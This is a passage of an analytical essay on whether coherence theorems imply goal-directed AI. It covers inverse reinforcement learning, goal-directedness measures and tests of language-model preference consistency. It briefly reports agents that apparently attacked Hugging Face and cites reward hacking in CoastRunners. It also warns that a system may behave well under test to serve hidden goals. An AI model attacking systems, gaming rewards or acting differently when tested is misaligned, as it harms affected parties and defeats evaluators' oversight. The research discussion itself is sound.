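The twitching robot is coherent, and nobody can pump money out of it, but it doesn't gather resources or protect itself. Neither does a system that always takes whichever option has the label "A". Shah therefore distinguished maximizing expected utility from goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that intuitively looks like the pursuit of a goal. He also considered a deterministic world in which an AI system can predict everything. Lotteries would be irrelevant there, and the theorem would imply little more than that the system's preferences are transitive. If advanced AI would be just as dangerous in that world, the danger can't come from the axioms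 about lotteries, and it is hard to see how it could follow from transitivity alone.

Shah didn't conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. He thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, but that this was a prediction about people and their methods, and no theorem could replace it. Another researcher who reviewed the essay thought that Yudkowsky had never claimed otherwise, and had instead assumed that a system has goals and argued that it must then maximize expected utility. Shah replied that readers had understood him to be making the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky intended.

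### Overlapping menus of histories

Shah's construction works for the same reason that a shopper can't violate GARP if her budget lines never meet. Suppose a system moves twice, left or right each time, so it has four possible histories: LL, LR, RL and RR. At the start, all four are on its menu. If it goes left, the menu shrinks to {LL, LR}. If it then goes right, it has chosen LR from both menus, so any preference ordering with LR at the top fits its choices.

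Learning the rest of the system's policy can't reveal a contradiction in its choices. Suppose it would also have gone right after a first move to the right, which means that it takes RR from {RL, RR}. The ordering LR > RR > LL > RL fits all of these choices. Every policy fits some ordering, because the two smaller menus, {LL, LR} and {RL, RR}, share no history, and whatever the system takes from the full menu must be something it would take from one of the smaller ones.

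A conflict becomes possible if we change what the system can do. Engineers can restore software to an earlier state, so suppose they reset this system and disable its left turn at the second move. Its menu is now {LR, RR}. If it took LR from all four histories, Sen's condition alpha requires it to take LR again. If it takes RR instead, no strict ordering fits its choices.

| What we know about a shopper | What we know about an AI system | Can a violation appear? |
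|---|---|---|
| One receipt | One run | No |
| Purchases from budgets that never cross | What it would do after every history | No |
| Purchases from budgets that cross | What it would do if it had other options | Yes |
| The same, but each day's coffee counts as a new good | The same, but each set of options makes LR a new history | No |

Another reviewer objected that Shah's construction works less well once we know a system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that haven't arisen. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is then not vacuous, which is the point in the third row. His concession is right only if the counterfactuals include choices from other menus, since his construction already covers everything the system would do after each history.

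Shah didn't think this rescued the argument he was attacking, which assumes only that a system is intelligent and so can't be used to predict what it would do in any particular situation. The reviewer thought the theorems were still useful for studying actual systems, such as an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that the bacterium needs to use its energy efficiently, the theorems imply something about how it should swim, and we can check whether it does. Shah accepted that too. On this account, the predictions depend on an assumption about what the bacterium is short of, which is a form of the borrowed-content charge.

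Ngo examined what the outcomes would have to be for the travelling agent to count as incoherent. If they are complete histories, the agent may prefer histories in which it travels in circles. If they are momentary states of the world, as Yudkowsky's example seems to require, paying to return to San Francisco looks like a mistake. Ngo found three problems with using momentary states. First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he allowed that a highly capable system would have good reason to preserve its own. Second, utility functions over momentary states exclude some ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand, because no single moment contains enough information to determine whether the author has succeeded. Third, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because it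 is older and has new memories. Each visit can therefore count as a different outcome, just as each cup of coffee can count as a different good if it is dated.

Ngo concluded that formal coherence predicts real behaviour poorly and that we should talk about goal-directedness instead, even though that idea is subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of an outcome but still stood by the general argument.

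### Does incoherence create pressure to change?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted Shah's construction but thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. An argument can show that some behaviour is more likely without ruling any behaviour out. She also pointed out that finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is coherent, because its actual preferences may still conflict.

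Her example is an assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it first got for $5. We could suppose that it likes this exact series of purchases. But if it actually wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

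Grace compares such a system to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically now, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

She describes three ways in which incoherence could lead to change: a system might revise its own preferences, its makers might revise them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She guesses that a system that trades red balls for blue ones at rates varying between ten and fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades, or for something unrelated to trading. With a consistent rate, it will waste less and have more effect on the world, so it will look more goal-directed. Revising its preferences in this way would rarely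 turn a system into the twitching robot.

This makes the fourth step of the coherence argument probabilistic, and Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate independence in experiments. She also assumes that an incoherent system would want to reform, which she doesn't think is obvious. If a system has nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it.

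Shah replied that he did not dispute most of this. He was arguing against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must care about something. Grace distinguished weak goals, where outcomes sometimes affect a system's decisions, from strong goals, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments might push a system from weak goals towards strong ones, but not on how hard. They also agreed that some other argument has to show that the system will have weak goals. Shah could imagine that argument failing for superintelligent expert systems. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Shah approved, Grace later wrote that coherence is consistent with any observed behaviour, but also that some pressure towards it should be expected.

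Ngo was less satisfied, and objected to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility. He compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be using the wrong concept. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that if similar injuries really did take away similar numbers of points, the concept would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo granted that, but thought that people designing AI systems were in the same position as the doctor building the liver, and needed to understand concepts, desires and instincts instead.

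Ngo also argued that Grace's appeal to inner preferences fails because she ends up identifying them by behaviour. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside a system counts as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. I think this defence is better than Ngo allows, because "a range of circumstances" includes choices the system hasn't faced, and those choices can conflict. But she would still need to specify which outcomes count as the same in different circumstances, and Ngo is right that nobody has a general way to do that for an AI system.

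In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tried to avoid the problem. He agreed that every object perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to what it actually causes and 0 to everything else. But he argued that if it is useful for you to model something as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to win may help us predict its moves, but calling a rock a maximizer teaches us nothing about it. Shah had already considered and rejected this account of goal-directedness. The account also can't establish in advance that an intelligent system will be worth modelling this way.

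### Does training supply the missing premise?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, commenting that Shah's essay had missed the point. Suppose a system will pay a penny to swap apples for cherries, cherries for bananas, and bananas for apples. A trader can take three cents from it and leave it with the fruit it started with. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results more than others, and strategies that repeat such cycles waste effort and score badly. Yudkowsky argued that evolution also selects against these strategies, which is why animals mostly behave as if they rank what they want. A system could logically prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. As evidence that trained systems pursue results in practice, he cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to a swarm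 of its own agents.

Another participant replied that the argument has two parts. Someone has to show that outcomes are what matters to the system before arguing that a highly competent system will act dangerously to achieve them. Shah had objected only to leaving out the first part. The participant thought training was a perfectly good reason to accept that part, since developers already reward systems for verifiable results, such as code that passes its tests. But this is a claim about how developers will train their systems, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. A third participant objected that people have always used "coherence arguments" to mean the whole family of arguments, including the claims about training.

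They also discussed a pretend stock market for a class of teenagers who don't care about finishing with the most money, but who enjoy making prices briefly match their favourite silly numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The answer was that these students would soon run out of money, and that anyone who did trade coherently would then dominate the market. This is Grace's third route, competition, which depends on the environment having a resource that everyone needs to keep playing.

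Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and doom 2*, gives several reasons why advanced systems might come to care only about future outcomes. One is that a system with mixed motives would end up caring only about outcomes after reflecting on its motives. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky ever claimed that all of a system's preferences would be about future outcomes. The difference matters because a system that cares about outcomes but also about something else, such as keeping its promises, might never make some profitable trades.

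If Yudkowsky is right about training, he has a good answer to anyone who expects a capable system to behave like the twitching robot. It is less clear how much the theorems contribute to that answer, since a training process that rewards results would discourage expensive round trips even if von Neumann and Morgenstern had never proved their theorem.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. That step needs a theorem showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms to a utility function and isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem, which people also cite, is about them, but Thornley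 and Shah agree that it supports only a conditional claim: an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. The theorem gives no reason to have complete preferences.

Sen's woman with job offers in Paris and London had incomplete preferences, and an AI system might have them too. Suppose a café's purchasing system can't rank a crate of coffee against a crate of tea. It still can't rank them when a $10 voucher is added to the coffee, even though it prefers coffee with the voucher to coffee without, so it isn't indifferent between coffee and tea. It may therefore swap coffee and a voucher for tea, and then swap the tea for plain coffee, losing the voucher without making any trade it considered bad.

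The system can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up coffee with the voucher, it refuses plain coffee and keeps the tea. It has to remember the options it turned down, but it doesn't have to predict which trades are coming, as long as it can always keep what it has.

Yudkowsky answered that Thornley had confused representation theorems, which show when a utility function exists, with coherence theorems, which are about avoiding dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can fairly be called a representation theorem, but this distinction doesn't produce a theorem that forces preferences to be complete. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called its title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems exist and are about a kind of coherence. The same commenter found completeness reasonable,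 but it is still an assumption.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tried to close the gap in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. His money pumps for completeness work much like the two swaps above, but he adds the principle that what an agent should rationally choose now depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's rule violates this principle, because two purchasing systems that both hold tea and can swap it for plain coffee may act differently if only one of them used to have a voucher. If we accept the principle, the system must be free to make the second swap whatever it did before, so its preferences permit a sure loss, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Without the principle, a system that remembers what it turned down never suffers the loss. Step two of Yudkowsky's argument assumes only that capable systems will avoid losing things for nothing, which a system can do without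 obeying Gustafsson's principle.

However, the rule protects only one system at a time. Suppose the café runs two copies that don't share memory. One holds coffee with a voucher and the other holds tea. A trader gives the first copy tea for its coffee and voucher, then gives the second copy plain coffee for its tea. Neither copy has accepted anything worse than an option it turned down, but between them they have lost the voucher. The café could fix this by making the system's preferences complete, or by giving each copy access to the other's records.

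## Which added assumptions make an AI's utility function predictive?

If a utility function can depend on everything a system has ever done, Shah's construction gives one that fits any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches. Saying that a system maximizes utility therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we restrict the utility function.

### Rewards that depend only on the present

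In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to maximize the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the system's current situation and action, not on its history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can express with such rewards. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses that task if exactly those policies are optimal.

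One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. In a café version, a robot alternates each minute between the kitchen and the terrace, regardless of its actions, and shows a red or a blue light in each place. The owner wants the two places to have different colours but doesn't mind which gets which. Let *K*ᵣ and *K*ᵦ be the robot's total rewards for showing red or blue in the kitchen, and *T*ᵣ and *T*ᵦ the totals for the terrace.

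| Kitchen | Terrace | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | *K*ᵣ + *T*ᵦ |
| blue | red | yes | *K*ᵦ + *T*ᵣ |
| red | red | no | *K*ᵣ + *T*ᵣ |
| blue | blue | no | *K*ᵦ + *T*ᵦ |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, and if the owner makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal too.

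Abel and colleagues prove similar results for tasks that rank policies or sequences of events. They also generated tasks at random in small environments and found that some were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. Their method for checking a task uses linear programming, as Afriat's test does, and produces a suitable reward whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the problem for tasks that involve several objectives or sensitivity to risk.

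These theorems restrict what a designer can ask for more than what an observer might see. Shah's method of rewarding a system for whatever it does still fits any single policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the system never stops running. An example of such a policy is always showing red in the kitchen and blue on the terrace.

Behaviour that depends on the past is harder to fit with a Markov reward. Suppose the robot shows red and blue on alternate visits to the kitchen, and the colour has no later effects. Such a reward can't make red better on one visit and blue better on the next, so the robot can be maximizing only if it is indifferent between them. But if the analyst includes the last colour shown in the state, a Markov reward can fit the alternation without indifference. The Markov restriction therefore has content only if the analyst fixes the list of states in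 advance, as with dated cups of coffee.

A stricter rule lets the reward depend on where the robot ends up but not on its own actions. Suppose a green button opens the kitchen, a red one opens the storeroom, and the robot presses green. An electrician then swaps the wires, and the robot knows it. If it presses green again and ends up in the storeroom, a reward for pressing green explains both choices, but no reward for being in particular rooms does unless the robot is indifferent between them. Requiring one reward to work in several environments can also rule out more than testing each environment separately. Abel and colleagues prove that a designer can express some tasks in each of several environments, but not with the same reward in all of them.

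### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward from behaviour. The constant utility function is a problem here too, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and added a penalty that favours simpler rewards.

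Many later methods assume that an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, which includes the rewards it leads to later. If a robot serves coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea 20 per cent, coffee must be worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than tea. A reward of zero for every drink no longer fits, because it would predict equal shares. But the percentages determine only the difference in value, so coffee could be worth 1.39 and tea 0, or 11.39 and 10.

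When actions have later consequences, the ambiguity is larger. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterized it for this kind of agent in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In a change called potential shaping, we assign every state a number, then add the current state's number to the agent's reward and subtract the next state's number, discounted by one step. These changes cancel along any route except for the starting state's number, which the agent's choices can't affect, so the agent behaves as before.

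The two explanations of the robot with the buttons differ in just this way. Suppose each run ends in the room the robot enters, and ignore discounting. We start with a reward of 1 for pressing green and give the kitchen a potential of 1. The charge for entering the kitchen cancels the reward for the button, leaving a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen. Observing the robot with the original wiring could not distinguish the two rewards, but once the electrician changes the wiring, they predict that the robot will press different buttons.

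*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimator can't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the agent never reaches. Researchers can still select one reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization that leaves a single candidate, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors rewards with a simple structure. Either convention is harmless while the environment stays the same, but neither lets us predict which button the robot will press after the wires change.

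*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the weaker goal of finding a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one. Even that can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

More varied observations help identify an agent's reward. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who sees an optimal agent in every possible environment can recover its reward, except for the zero point and the unit. Varied environments narrow down an agent's possible rewards much as crossing budget lines narrow down a shopper's possible preferences, which explains why economists and engineers find inferred preferences useful despite the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two projects that assumed people mostly choose well. A Danish study inferred car buyers' preferences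 under very high taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of tax rates Denmark had never tried. A Google Maps model learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Simplicity and mistakes

Without that assumption, the observer has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Suppose a café customer says she wants to lose weight but orders cake every day. She may love cake and choose well. She may want to lose weight and have a weak will. Or she may hate cake and always choose what she likes least.

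Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into policies. Any reward fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. It is natural to hope that the simplest combination is the right one, but they argue that it usually won't be. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination, and they show that three silly combinations are always close to the shortest:

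- The reward is zero, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any combination that produces the policy contains enough information to describe it, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Each silly combination consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so it isn't much more complex than that. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the combination about as simple as before. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a customer who loves cake and chooses what they like from one who hates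 cake and chooses what they dislike.

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of human values is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages that can briefly express operations such as "reverse the sign". That seems a mild requirement, since a language that fails it would have to be designed to favor the correct account.

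Their claim that the correct combination is *more* complex than the silly ones has weaker support. They call it a conjecture and cite evidence that people disagree, and change their own minds, about what counts as a mistake. If human behaviour comes from goals and a planner, its shortest description might have to include both. But that would only make the correct combination as simple as the silly ones, so simplicity still wouldn't distinguish them.

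People also infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. Some of these could be modest. If we assume that the customer pursues her reward better than chance, we exclude the zero reward, the third combination and any reversal of a reward that she pursues well. The second combination remains possible because its planner is perfect by its own standard, but we can exclude it by forbidding rewards for actions as such. Even with both assumptions, we can't tell whether she loves cake or has a weak will.

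Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, so the observer can still predict what she will order despite the theorem. The difficulty is in designing a system to help her. Without assumptions about her planner, there is always some reward that fits her behaviour and makes the system's shortfall at least half the worst possible, whatever the system does.

Shah made the related point, in a comment on Grace's essay, that anyone who expects an AI system to care about something simple has already assumed that it has goals.

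### How much does a goal help to predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, it works like this:

1. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
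2. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actions. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each action the system took.
3. Subtract the score of a uniformly random guess.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, which scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction equal probability scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

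A constant utility function has a MEG of zero, because it predicts no better than guessing. Selten's measure of predictive success also gives a theory no credit for passing a test that any behaviour would pass. When a system makes one choice and picks one of the *m* actions out of *n* that its goal ranks as equally best, Selten's measure is 1 − *m*/*n* and MEG is ln(*n*/*m*). Both then depend only on *m*/*n*, the share of actions that would pass. If five of ten actions are equally best, the scores are 0.5 and 0.69. If all ten are, both scores are zero.

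Unlike Selten's measure, MEG gives credit for partial success. Over ten trials, the theory that a mouse always goes towards the cheese allows one of the 1,024 possible patterns. If the mouse goes the wrong way twice, the theory fails, so Selten's measure gives it −1/1,024. The mouse's MEG over those ten choices is about 1.9.

Selten's measure does better than MEG when the analyst doesn't know the utility function and may search for one. MEG takes the highest score that any permitted utility function achieves, so allowing more functions can never lower it. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. Its MEG for cheese is 0, but its MEG for its own movements is 0.69, because a preference for going left predicts its behavior perfectly. Selten's measure would give 0, because every deterministic policy passes if utility may depend on the system's actions. MacDermott and colleagues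 acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG in that case. They avoid the problem by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, and mention a penalty for complex functions as an alternative.

They tested MEG in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, MEG for the stated reward fell, because more policies would do well by accident. MEG stayed high when a program searched for the utility function, because the agents had headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted their behavior better than the stated reward did.

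MEG can't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, either. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest an adjustment that would make its score negative. Because MEG measures behavior only in the situations a system actually encounters, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move.

Failure on a hard task can also make a system look aimless. To deal with this, Tom Everitt and his colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that takes into account what a model is able to do and distinguishes goal-directedness from performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure and cites a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and his colleagues that an observer can learn little about a system's goals from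 its behaviour if the system has a mistaken picture of its environment.

### What training can supply

Yudkowsky's answer to the twitching robot was that training would remove such behaviour. Unlike a shopper's receipts, training also lets developers name a utility function before they see how the system behaves, because they know what they rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. Anyone who assumed that it wanted to win the race would have predicted its behaviour badly, but the score it was trained on explains the circles.

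But developers reward a system only for what it does during training. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, and no reward can make one better than the other. A trained system may have learned either policy, and we would find out which only if something put it in that state. So even if the developers rewarded *R*, we can't conclude that the system will pursue *R* in new situations without an assumption about how it generalizes.

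To support that assumption, researchers could change the environment so that the training reward and a rival explanation predict different actions, as with the swapped buttons. They should also compare the reward's predictions with those of a model that just copies the system's past behaviour. If the copying model predicts equally well in new situations, the reward doesn't improve the predictions.

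Arghal and colleagues did something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it to reach a goal square in a grid of walls and open squares. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The assumption that it is trying to reach the goal predicts most of its moves, but we can't tell from the others whether it has a slight preference for keys or mistakenly believes it needs one.

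Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. They could decode a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, as well as some of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with both. This can help distinguish a model that has misjudged where the goal is from one that isn't trying to reach it. However, a model can represent a place without having it as a goal. The researchers also warn that a system with other goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

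The model in this experiment got its goal from a prompt, so the results are better evidence about how it follows instructions than about the goals it learned in training. To test Yudkowsky's claim more directly, researchers could train otherwise identical systems on different rewards and check whether their behavior in new situations differs in the ways those rewards predict.

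## Do language models choose consistently, and what would that show?

Economists can test a language model in much the same way as they test a shopper. The prompt gives an income and the prices of some goods, and the model replies with the amounts it would buy. The researcher repeats this with many budgets and checks the answers against GARP. As in other experiments, the researcher can choose budgets that cross.

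In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first widely cited test of this kind, on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with a 50% chance for each. In one round, each point might return 80 cents in the first asset and 20 cents in the second. They did 100 runs of 25 rounds, with different rates of return in each round. They repeated the test with three other pairs of goods, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

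| Goods | Runs out of 100 that satisfied GARP | Average CCEI | People's average CCEI | Model's CCEI, prices reworded | Model's CCEI, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

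The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 per cent of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. Telling the model that it was a young child, or a decision maker with a college education, made no significant difference.

Small changes to the task made the model much less consistent. The reworded prompt gave the number of points needed for one dollar instead of the number of dollars for one point, so "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". The budgets were the same, but the scores fell, and they fell again when the model had to pick from a list of 11 allocations on the budget line. People's scores also fell in some of the tasks, but by less. Each score measures consistency across 25 choices with the same wording, so a defender can't explain the lower scores by saying that rewording creates new options.

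### A rule that always passes

The high scores in the original version may have a simpler explanation than a taste for meat or money. Chen and colleagues fitted a standard utility function to the model's choices. It has two parameters, the weight on one good and how readily one good can replace the other. Both estimates were close to 0.5 in all four tasks.

If both are exactly 0.5, utility is proportional to √*x* + √*y* or its square, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two goods. The best choice is then to divide the points in proportion to the two rates printed in the prompt. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, that means 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. A program that did only this arithmetic would never violate GARP, whatever the goods were.

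This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used the rule. But people's estimates varied much more between tasks, as we would expect if they cared about what they were buying. The rule would also help to explain why the way the prompt stated the prices mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the lower scores. Phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in the text that models learn from, and may make a model more likely to choose the midpoint when a task is unfamiliar.

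### Utilities from pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the much broader claim that large language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times with the two outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

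They then fitted a random utility model, which treats each outcome's utility as a draw from a bell curve with its own average and spread. The more one outcome's average exceeds another's, relative to their spreads, the more often the language model should choose it. The fitted utilities predicted larger language models' choices more accurately than smaller ones'. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by tossing a fair coin.

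Neither result is enough to show that a model has definite preferences, because a model that always answered "A" would do well on both. Its choices, averaged over the two orders, would be split evenly between the outcomes in every pair, and a constant utility function would fit that perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models more often picked the same outcome in both orders, which is evidence that those models did have definite preferences.

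When a model kept answering "A" after the options were swapped, the researchers interpreted this as indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. Treating such answers as indifference also made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out choices.

This is good evidence that the model wasn't just answering "A" to everything. But it could have had incomplete preferences, like Sen's woman with jobs in Paris and London. To distinguish this from indifference, we could offer it $3,010 or the car. If it had been exactly indifferent at $3,000, the extra $10 should make it take the money in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, it either couldn't rank the two or had a slight bias towards the first option that outweighed $10.

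Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lotteries values closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering. The two findings are compatible, since the average error can shrink while many individual choices still violate an axiom.

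### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise against *Utility Engineering* a version of the charge that a utility function can be fitted to any choices. They note that philosophers often say utility representations "come cheap". That is too strong for a utility function that predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Their more interesting objection is that a model's values should also extend to new cases. For example, if a customer prefers coffee to juice, and a better coffee to an ordinary one, she should prefer the better coffee to juice.

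They took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, giving a ladder of seven. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. These are the percentages of cases in which some of the models passed, with and without reasoning before the answer:

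| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

A model's choices form a cycle if it picks rung 5 over rung 4, rung 4 over some statement, and that statement over rung 5. The models could rank the rungs correctly, since they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time in direct comparisons. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the Mini version, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5.

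But a model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. If its win rate falls from 90 per cent at rung 4 to 85 per cent at rung 5, it fails, although it still prefers both rungs to the statement. Mazeika and colleagues' random utility model permits such a fall, because rung 5 can have a higher average utility than rung 4 but a much wider spread. Only a fall from above 50 per cent to below it shows a cycle. Ajavi and colleagues say that most win rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent, so many of the falls may have crossed 50 per cent, but the score doesn't distinguish those falls from the others.

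A model can also pass if its choices don't depend on the rung. For example, if it rejects all seven rungs every time, its win rate stays at 0 and so never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, but its average win rates changed least from one rung to the next. It also wrote the ladders, although GPT-5.5 checked them. A fairer comparison would count only the cases where a model's choices changed somewhere on the ladder.

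### A utility for every word

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) looks for a model's preferences in its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the model picks that token with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *u*ᵢ/τ, where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is the formula of a standard random utility model in economics, with the logits as utilities.

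By itself, the match has no empirical content. Setting *u*ᵢ = τ ln *P*ᵢ reproduces any set of positive probabilities exactly, so even a model that only completed nursery rhymes would have utilities. Buchanan and Foster accept that the axioms don't follow from a model's architecture, and test them separately. They also assume that utility depends on an investment's expected return and risk, so choices from different menus can conflict.

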